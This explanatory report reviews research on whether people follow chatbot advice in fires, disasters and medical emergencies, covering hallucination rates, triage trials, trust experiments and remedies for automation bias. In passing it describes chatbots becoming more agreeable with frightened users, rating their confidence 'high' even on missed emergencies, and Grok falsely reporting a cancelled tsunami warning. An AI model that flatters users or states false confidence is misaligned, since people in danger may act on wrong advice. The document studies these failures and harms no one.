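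Someone considering a career change has months to reconsider, and the users pressed the models to agree. Nobody knows whether a user's fear in a fire would also make a chatbot more likely to agree. If it does, the chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence that a plan is safe. Suppose the visitor thinks west has a 50% chance of being safe, and the chatbot agrees with 95% of good plans. If it agrees with only 10% of bad plans, its agreement raises the chance that west is safe to 90% (0.95 / 1.05). If fear makes it agree with 60% of bad plans, the chance rises only to 61% (0.95 / 1.55), though she would feel reassured in both cases.

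Other people's opinions can also affect an answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks from friends or relatives who played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the share of ChatGPT Health's recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The remarks clearly made the advice less stable. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the evidence for that effect is weak because the count was only 21 of 40.

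The visitor should probably tell the chatbot which way the crowd is going, because that is useful information. But if the chatbot gives weight to such remarks, it may recommend west because everyone is going west. She may then count the crowd's choice twice, once when she sees it and again when the chatbot repeats it.

### Admitting ignorance

Developers can train a language model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, but a model that declines too readily fails to answer some questions it would have answered correctly.

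Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this balance with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. It actually covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50% (20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right), although only 20% of its responses are false.

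A model can answer most questions correctly and still have a high hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of refusing. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 67%, according to Artificial Analysis. Its overall score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, was 43. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73% (24 / 33). The lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that hardly ever guessed. The next lowest were 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B.

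For most everyday questions, a knowledgeable model that sometimes guesses may be more useful than a cautious one with less knowledge. But no model can determine which stairwell is safe for the visitor without a floor plan or a report of the fire, so its general knowledge hardly matters compared with whether it guesses.

Suppose 100 visitors ask a chatbot which of two stairwells to take. If the models guess as often as they do on the test, and half of the guesses are right, Claude Fable 5.1 would name a stairwell for about 73 visitors and send about 36 of them the wrong way. G9v3-3B would name one for 12 and send six the wrong way. The true numbers could be much lower, because a chatbot's inability to see a building is more obvious than a gap in its knowledge of obscure facts.

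A chatbot's stated confidence may not help a user spot a guess. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 15 chatbots to rate their confidence in each recommendation. The chatbots rated it "high" about 96% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they missed.

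## Whether people follow chatbots in disasters and medical emergencies

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone asks for advice and then acts on it. Measuring how often that happens requires surveys of who asks and experiments in which people make a decision after getting the advice, not just tests of the answers. Most experiments with real chatbots concern illness, and much less is known about how people respond to chatbot advice in fires, floods and storms.

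### How many people ask

In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used one daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The share who used chatbots was 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. These figures cover every kind of use, so they don't show how many people would ask a chatbot for help during an emergency such as a fire.

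No published survey appears to measure how many people consult a chatbot during a storm, fire, flood or sudden illness. The nearest figure comes from a 2025 Pew survey, described in Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source*, in which 1% of adults said they turn first to a chatbot for information about a breaking news event. Another 36% turn first to a preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. The 1% probably understates how many people see AI advice, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results and because a chatbot may be someone's second or third source. The figure also covers people seeking news about an event, whose needs differ from those of people trying to escape one.

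The share of people who consult a chatbot in an emergency matters as much as the share of those who follow its advice. Suppose 1,000 people are in a burning building and four out of five of those who consult a chatbot do what it recommends. Eight people would act on its advice if 1% consulted one, compared with 240 if 30% did, which is enough to change how crowded a stairwell is.

A poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Most of these users said they wanted quick advice. The poll surveyed 1,343 adults, 29% of whom had asked a chatbot about their physical health, according to Medical Economics' *1 in 3 adults now turn to AI for health advice* (2026).

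Some of these people use the chatbot for triage. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 41% of users in the same poll said they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment. She does this when she has already judged the problem to be minor.

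Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that about 42% of those who asked a chatbot about their physical health never followed up with a professional. That is about 12% of all adults (0.29 × 0.42). This does not necessarily mean they deferred to the chatbot, since many may have asked about a cold or received sound advice to wait. Measuring deference would require knowing what the chatbot recommended and what the person would have done without it. Chatbots have not replaced doctors, as about eight in ten adults had asked a health professional for information in the past year, according to PBS.

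### When a government warning and an AI warning conflict

The closest evidence on disasters comes from *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, which reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When the two warnings agreed, participants trusted them more and were more willing to protect themselves. When the warnings conflicted, participants tended to follow the higher-level one, presumably the one that announced the greater danger. Anticipated regret, which people feel when they imagine their choice turning out badly, contributed to this tendency.

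So the more trusted source does not automatically win. Suppose a typhoon is approaching, the government has issued a mild warning and an AI system a severe one. A resident thinks there is only a 10% chance that the AI system is right. If she leaves for nothing, she loses a night's sleep on a relative's sofa. If she stays and the severe warning was right, the result is 50 times as bad. Leaving is the better choice when:

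chance that the severe warning is right > 1 / 50 = 2%

She should therefore leave, even though she thinks the AI system is probably wrong. If the government had issued the severe warning and the AI system the mild one, she would still leave. She uses the same rule in both cases, but an observer who saw only the first might see automation bias, and one who saw only the second might see algorithm aversion.

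If many people reason this way, an AI system that exaggerates danger will cause needless evacuations, while one that plays down danger will do less harm if an official warning is also in force. In 2025, Grok falsely reported that the authorities had cancelled a tsunami warning. That case doesn't fit this pattern, because anyone who relied on the report saw no conflicting source and had no higher-level warning to follow.

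The result applies poorly to the visitor at the corridor door. Following either the chatbot or the crowd means leaving, and neither direction is obviously more cautious, so anticipated regret doesn't help her choose between them. The participants were also responding to scenarios online, and an AI warning can come from a forecasting system rather than a chatbot. An average difference in trust, even a reliable one, doesn't show how many people would change their decision.

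Conflicting warnings can also occur outside experiments. OECD's *Unauthorized AI-Generated Typhoon Forecasts by Bloggers Violate Chinese Law* (2026) describes bloggers who used AI weather models to publish and sell typhoon and rainfall forecasts, although Chinese law reserves public forecasts for official agencies. Experts warned that the forecasts could spread misinformation and cause panic, but it is unknown whether any residents acted on them.

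### Official alerts that AI helped to write

People can also follow a chatbot's output without knowing it. In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias hit the American Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, and a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic showing where a jet of high winds might threaten the coast. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that the graphic was inaccurate and that the manager had made it with a chatbot. Laura Myers, director of a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, heard about the graphic from a meteorologist. She said the manager had wanted local people to focus on the risk in their county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

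The emergency manager relied on the chatbot here, and he made a commission error by publishing the graphic. Residents who saw it were relying on a county official. If they trust official warnings more than AI ones, as the Chinese participants did, they would be more likely to believe an AI error in an official graphic than the same error from a chatbot. There is no report that anyone changed their plans because of the graphic.

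Bittle writes that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think many staff already use it. A chatbot can quickly turn a rough draft into plain sentences, which is useful because emergency managers often write in jargon or leave out facts they assume everyone knows.

Texas Connect (2025) reports that University of Texas researchers found that people often perceived AI-generated messages as more credible than human-written ones. This finding and that of the Chinese experiments can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the Texas research concerns who wrote the message and the Chinese experiments concern which institution issued it. Together they suggest that AI-written messages issued by a government could be the most convincing, which is useful when the alert is right and dangerous when it is wrong. No one seems to have tested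 that combination directly.

Junfeng Jiao, a member of the Texas team, thinks age explains much of the difference in people's trust in AI. The article cites a report in which about 40% of millennials and members of Generation Z said they trusted AI more than humans in most cases. The report came from Pearl.com, which runs an AI platform and so has an interest in the result.

According to PreventionWeb, emergency managers are often sceptical of AI at first and become much more willing to adopt it after hands-on experience, though their concerns about accuracy persist. Their growing willingness could mean that they have learned what the tool does well, or it could be the start of complacency.

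Little research has measured how the public reacts to mistakes in such alerts. Researchers planned an experiment with 420 people that would vary whether a hurricane alert came from an AI or a human and whether it gave a wrong shelter address, but no results appear to have been published.

*Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 441 Black, Hispanic and white Florida residents discussed hurricane preparation with GPT-4 chatbots. Participants found chatbots with an informal tone friendlier, but they found chatbots more credible when they wrote formally or adapted their messages to the participant's culture. People who found the chatbot more credible also reported better preparedness outcomes, such as stronger intentions to look for disaster information.

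Zhao and colleagues randomized the chatbot's tone and cultural tailoring but could not randomize how credible people found it. People who already meant to prepare may have found it more credible. The advice was also about preparing before a storm, so nobody had to decide whether to follow it during a flood.

### Where medical advice gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), people had to get advice from the chatbot themselves. Each of the 1,298 British adults in the trial received one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants imagined the illness was their own and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions that had influenced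 their choice.

The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
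|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot did far worse than the models alone. In each of the three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups, which puts its rate under 50%. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action.

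The table shows roughly where relevant conditions were lost. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on average. In conversation with participants, this fell to about 69%, a drop of 26 percentage points, partly because participants left out details and partly because the models answered badly. In participants' final answers, it fell by at least another 34 points, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had already named a relevant condition.

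Participants had trouble recognising which suggestions were good. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants' judgement added very little.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, either in response to a question from the model or unprompted. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited the model's possible replies.

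The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a person in Britain. In the most serious case, two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

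People also judged the advice in different ways. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is a poor test because chatbots rarely rate their own confidence below high. Another appears to have deliberately withheld a fact to check the chatbot's suggestions against it, which is clever but takes time.

None of these findings shows simple over-reliance. If participants had copied every condition the chatbot mentioned, they would have named a relevant one about 69% of the time, twice as often as they did. Copying everything works for a list, where wrong entries aren't penalized, but not for choosing a stairwell, because a visitor can take only one.

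The choice of action is closer to her problem, and on average the chatbots neither helped nor harmed people in making it. About 43% of responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. When given all the facts, GPT-4o chose the right action about 20 percentage points more often than participants did, while Llama 3 did so only about five points more often. Someone who gave GPT-4o every fact and followed its advice would still have chosen wrongly more than a third of the time.

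Bean and colleagues' participants chose badly when the chatbot left the decision to them, which is a reason for caution about conditional advice. But they had to choose between diagnoses they could not test, whereas people told to act if they see smoke can check for it themselves.

The trial ran in autumn 2024, and current models are far more capable. They still miss some emergencies when tested alone, as the results on triage show, but they would probably improve on the first column of the table. They may or may not improve what users do. A newer model might ask better questions and so recover symptoms that the user forgot. But it might also list its suggestions in the same way and leave the user no better at choosing among them.

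Tests with simulated users alone can't settle whether people follow chatbots in emergencies. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time. How well they named relevant conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

### The same advice from a nurse and from a machine

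Participants in the British trial knew they were using a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have treated a nurse's advice differently. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this by showing 1,502 American adults invented conversations in which a person asks for health advice. The wording stayed the same, but participants read that the answers came from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

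One conversation was about whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and the other was about whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. About half the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as to seek emergency care at once. The others read accurate but surprising advice, such as to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely in that patient. The table gives average ratings over the two conversations.

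| Supposed source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Whether the patient should take it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |

The human nurse had a clear but modest advantage. Participants also rated the source's competence from 1 to 7, giving the human nurse an average of 5.60 and the AI nurse 4.82, so many evidently thought the AI nurse was competent. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of the AI nurse would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human nurse about one time in three.

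Participants found surprising advice less credible than expected advice, whoever gave it. The gap was larger when the stakes were higher, at 0.48 points for the chest pain and 0.20 for the eggs. The nurse's lead over the machines did not change significantly between the two, so there was no sign that higher stakes made participants more suspicious of AI.

To the visitor, "go east" is odd advice when everyone is running west. If the result carries over, she will discount the advice because it clashes with what she expects, just as she would if a human stranger gave it over the phone. This could save her from bad advice, but it could also stop her from taking good advice when a second opinion is most valuable.

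Landrum and colleagues found that calling a chatbot an "AI nurse" did not make its advice more credible than ChatGPT's. This is mild evidence that a building owner could not gain much extra trust by calling a program an evacuation assistant. However, a label about training is weaker than visible approval from the people who run the building, and the study did not test the effect of such approval.

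The survey may exaggerate how much the source of advice matters, because Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not correctly say whether the advice came from a nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. Outside an experiment, people often don't notice or remember the source, so it would affect them less.

People who were sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Landrum says in Dolan (2026), *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that this part of the study was exploratory and needs repeating. She also says the study can't show whether people can tell right advice from wrong, or how they would respond in a real health scare.

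### Algorithm aversion and ready compliance

Research on whether people welcome or resist machine advice has long been mixed. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry, and the third-person effect* (2026) contrasts two findings from 2019. Logg and colleagues found "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer a machine's judgement to a human's in some settings. Castelo and colleagues found that people resist algorithms on tasks that seem subjective. Summarising other research, Zhao and colleagues explain that people doubt an algorithm can take their individual circumstances into account, which may make health decisions seem subjective.

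Which way out of a building is safe seems like an objective question, so on this account the visitor should resist the machine less. But Filiz and colleagues found more aversion when a decision was serious, and choosing an escape route is serious, which suggests the visitor should resist it more.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence that people follow chatbots' advice. In this trial, a representative sample of 2,302 British residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

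In the control group, 59.5% said the same. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better measure of what advice on a real problem adds than the headline figure of three-quarters. The high figure for hobbies may mean that people readily try a suggestion about gardening, or that some people say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed advice.

Giving GPT-4o personal details about the participant raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People in a fire have little time to type such details, but they might also be slightly more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that already stores information about them.

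Among people with problems of "very high" severity, 62% still reported following the advice, the lowest rate of any severity level. Luettgau and colleagues detected no difference between how often people reported following high-stakes and low-stakes advice. They did not assign people to serious or trivial problems, so these comparisons don't show how severity itself affects whether people follow advice.

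The trial is also weak evidence of deference. It did not record what participants would have done anyway, and someone already planning to see a doctor can "follow" advice to see one. Participants who followed the advice were also mostly following reasonable suggestions. Only about 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a safety filter blocked those, so the trial can't show how people would have treated dangerous advice. Shaw and Nave's puzzles, in which people followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, are still better evidence on that question.

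Aversion and compliance are easier to reconcile if we consider whether people had another source of advice. The students in Filiz's study chose between a human expert and an algorithm, and the Chinese residents could compare the AI warning with a government one. Many people in both groups leaned towards the human or the institution. Luettgau's participants had a chatbot's suggestion and no other adviser in the study, and most said they had acted on it. A person alone at night with a strange smell in her flat is more like Luettgau's participants, while the visitor in the corridor is more like the students and residents because the crowd is another source of advice.

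Bean and colleagues warn that even occasional mistakes could lead users to disregard a chatbot's advice. In an evacuation, that loss of trust may come too late, because users may not notice a mistake until they have followed the chatbot's directions into a smoke-filled stairwell.

### Why stated trust is a poor guide to action

A person's trust in a chatbot is a judgement about one adviser. What she does depends on how that adviser compares with the alternatives. If all mistakes are equally costly, she should follow the chatbot when:

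chance that the chatbot is right > chance that her best alternative is right

Suppose one woman has to choose between two exits, and her only clue is the advice of a chatbot she thinks is right 60% of the time. She follows it because her own guess would have only a 50% chance of being right. Another woman thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time, but she ignores it because a fire warden she considers 95% reliable is pointing the other way. In a survey, the second woman would report more trust in the chatbot, although only the first followed its advice.

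Trust can reduce protective action. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a systematic review, found that trust in the authorities was associated with more protective action in some disasters and less in others. After floods in Germany and Britain, people who distrusted the authorities were more likely to evacuate late. In Wenchuan, China, people with more trust took fewer precautions, and the review suggests that trust made them feel safer. Someone who relies on a phone to find an exit might pay less attention to the evacuation plan on the wall, though no one seems to have tested this.

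People can also doubt a source without checking it. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey of 115 patients and relatives, 62% were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of medical information from AI, but 78% had not discussed such information with a health professional. At least 40% were therefore concerned but had not discussed the information with a professional. Some may have checked elsewhere or decided that it wasn't worth a doctor's time. Still, a questionnaire about trust would have made these people look more careful than their behaviour suggests.

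People can fail to check a chatbot's answer because they trust it, or because they are confident they would recognise a bad one. In another poll, KFF found that most people who use AI or social media for health information feel able to tell what is true, and suggested that this may be why few of them verify what they find.

Reports of past behaviour can also be inaccurate or ambiguous. In one of the robot experiments, more people said they had chosen the robot's guidance than actually reached the corridor it led to. Luettgau's participants had to recall what they had done several weeks earlier, and "following advice" could mean anything from changing jobs to taking one walk.

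### What a scenario read at leisure leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from people who read about an emergency on a screen, because researchers can't ethically cause real medical emergencies or fires. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that written cases leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms.

Even a calm person in a smoky corridor can behave differently from someone answering a questionnaire, because she has less time and less information.

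In a written scenario, someone has already noticed the symptoms, judged them worth mentioning and put them in order. Even so, more than half of the first messages that Bean and colleagues examined left out necessary information. A person in a fire has to notice the facts herself, and she may have time for only one message.

If hurry keeps people from sending a second message, it could make a chatbot considerably less reliable before anyone decides whether to follow it. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time when it has all the facts and 50% of the time when it has only some of them. If people send only a first message, and 14 out of 30 are complete, the chatbot is right about 69% of the time. If another seven of the 30 people complete their account in a later message, that rises to 78%. The accuracy figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that those seven eventually supplied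 everything the model needed.

Time also affects how much of the answer people read. Landrum's participants typically spent about 12 minutes on the whole survey and could read each conversation to the end before rating the advice. The visitor might stop after one sentence and miss a warning in the next.

Another difference is that asking people to rate the credibility of advice prompts them to evaluate it, a check they tend to skip under automation bias. Skitka's written scenarios had much the same effect. Landrum's results may show how people judge chatbot advice when they stop to think about it, which is the step they are most likely to skip in a hurry.

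Real emergencies could make people follow chatbots more or less often than these studies suggest. If people checked a chatbot's advice less, they would defer to it more. But many would have no time to type a question, or would see a warden or a crowd and put the phone away. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not make people consult the chatbot or follow it more often. The British trial is a reasonable starting point for predicting what someone would do if her father collapsed at home, because she may have several minutes to ask a chatbot for advice while an ambulance is on its way. It is a much weaker guide to how people would choose between two stairwells in ten seconds.

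## Ways to reduce harmful deference, and the time they cost

A good remedy for harmful deference makes people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject correct advice much more often. In a fire, it also has to work within seconds. Training happens beforehand, so it takes no time during the fire, but making people answer a question before they get advice uses time they may not have.

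### Before the emergency

People learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being told that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during practice, when it missed two of ten faults.

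In the test, the aid raised nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed a second fault, the rates were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one real failure had helped the warned students almost as much as training had helped the others.

The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the repair it recommended. The two groups hardly differed. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch for them but not to doubt a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same team, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more but did not make them watch more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

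Only 23 students took part, so the percentages are rough. But a chatbot that names the wrong stairwell makes the same kind of mistake as an aid that gives a wrong diagnosis. People may have to see the chatbot give bad directions before they learn to doubt its directions, and catching it in an error about history may not help.

Checking the relevant readings does not always prevent a wrong repair. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had first looked at every reading they needed to disprove the diagnosis.

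Lessons about automation bias cut commission errors in Skitka's flight task by about a third, but the students who had these lessons still made more than two of the six possible errors. This result is consistent with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

Longer courses don't eliminate harmful deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment. If all the harm fell on the three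 flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Seeing a machine's errors can also make people use it less for everything. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw diagrams and get 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. The more errors they saw, the less they would pay to use the tool on further tasks. Someone who stops using a chatbot after it gives bad directions also misses its good advice, such as staying out of the lifts.

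Teaching people a physical check may work better than teaching them a general distrust of chatbots. Ambulance clinicians told Hou and colleagues that under stress they fall "to the level of training". People who have practised feeling a door before opening it might therefore still do so in a fire, when they would forget a lecture on automation bias. Drills also provide feedback, but they reach the people who work in a building, not first-time visitors.

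### In the answer

Changes to how a chatbot presents its answers affect everyone who asks it a question. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three such changes on 400 Americans, who answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then revise their answer. The experimenters had selected the advice so that half of it was good. Some participants saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's less certain words highlighted in red, or with the reasoning but not the final answer.

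On the logic questions, only the reminder clearly improved appropriate reliance. The highlighting and the missing answer made people reject more wrong advice, but also tended to make them follow less of the right advice. None of the three improved appropriate reliance on the estimates, and none significantly improved final accuracy on either task. Advice raised accuracy on the logic questions from 36% to 46%. Participants would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the advice had it.

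The reminder may have worked because participants answered only four questions and had little time to get used to it, whereas Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" repeatedly. A warning that appears only when the chatbot lacks an essential fact, such as "I have no information about where the fire is", would be rarer than a standard disclaimer and would tell the visitor which fact is missing.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 clinicians to decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, using a tool that recommended admission or discharge. All but one wanted such a tool to state its uncertainty. Twenty also wanted to see the factors behind a recommendation, but showing them did not significantly change the clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding. The tool never stated its uncertainty,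 so the study did not test whether doing so would help.

Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and found that three features help reduce over-reliance: first-person expressions of uncertainty, explanations designed to help people verify an answer, and the AI's criticism of its own output. The review covers generative AI in general, not emergencies.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The visitor can check "Go east unless there is smoke at the door" at a glance, but she can't check a claim that the east stairwell has better ventilation. An explanation she can't check may even do harm, since a relevant but misleading reason persuaded people to follow robots in the virtual office.

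For wildfires and storms, a chatbot could also give the time of its latest information and link to the official order. If Cal Fire's chatbot had put a date on its containment figure, users could have seen that the figure was six days old. Opening a link takes time, though, and the page may not load on an overloaded network. None of these experiments tested a date or a link, or gave people a tight deadline.

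All these additions make an answer longer, and Hou and colleagues note that people in medical emergencies often disregard tools they find cumbersome or slow. It is probably safest to put the action and the condition for changing course in the first sentence, the time the information dates from in the second, and everything else after that.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is any step that interrupts a person who is quickly accepting an answer and makes her think about it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), it began in medicine and aviation with checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

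Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to encourage people to think before accepting AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

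When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without. But people working without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the 30-second wait.

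Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since accuracy improved so much when the AI was wrong, it must have fallen when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. This fall was smaller than the gain on questions with wrong advice, but it applied to three times as many questions, so the two nearly cancelled out.

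Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who stop responding to warnings when there are too many. People also tend to find the most effective methods frustrating.

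A gentler method is to interrupt people only when the AI disagrees with them. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their own. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

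Participants kept their answer in 84% of cases when the AI wrongly contradicted a correct answer, and in 41% of cases when it rightly contradicted a wrong one. The table applies the reported rates to 1,000 pairs of photographs.

| What happened | AI right (925 pairs) | AI wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Person agreed with the AI and saw no advice | 827 right answers | 19 wrong answers |
| Person disagreed and kept the first answer | 40 wrong answers | 47 right answers |
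| Person disagreed and switched | 58 right answers | 9 wrong answers |

Participants made 68 errors in their final answers, down from 117 in their first answers. Copying the AI every time would have produced 75. So people who answered before seeing the AI's verdict did slightly better than the AI alone, but not significantly better than when they saw the verdict with the photographs.

The method's main weakness is the 19 cases in which both were wrong, because nothing prompted the person to think again. Such cases could be more common with a chatbot. If the visitor types that she is about to follow everyone west, a chatbot that tends to agree with frightened users won't warn her when west is dangerous. In a corridor, she also couldn't tell whether a silent chatbot agreed with her or was still loading.

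Kokje and colleagues also let 80 people choose when to see the AI's verdict, which is how people normally use a chatbot. Participants asked for it on about 27% of the pairs and agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy did not change. People seem to ask when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to spot a mistake.

A chatbot could instead ask a question before it advises, such as "Can you see smoke at either door?" This would make the visitor look, as cognitive forcing is meant to, and give the chatbot a fact it lacks. In the meal and face-matching experiments, a person's first answer did not change the AI's advice. A question that improves both the advice and the user's attention could therefore work better than those results suggest, but it requires an extra message.

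### When a check costs more than it saves

The strongest objection to these remedies is that they were tested at a desk, not in an emergency. In a fire, the seconds they take may matter more than the errors they prevent, and the remedies may lead people to reject advice that would have saved them.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured both errors and time in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 people used a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants worked against two timers, one with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. The table compares people who saw the advice immediately with people who had to answer before seeing it. The weaker medicine scores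 half a point.

| Condition | Time per alien | Followed weaker or wrong advice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice at once | 76 seconds | 41% | 77% |
| No timers, answer first | 79 seconds | 36% | 79% |
| Timers, advice at once | 41 seconds | 59% | 74% |
| Timers, answer first | 55 seconds | 44% | 76% |

Without timers, having to answer first made no significant difference on any measure. With timers, it added 14 seconds and reduced how often people followed flawed advice by 15 percentage points, but scores were about the same.

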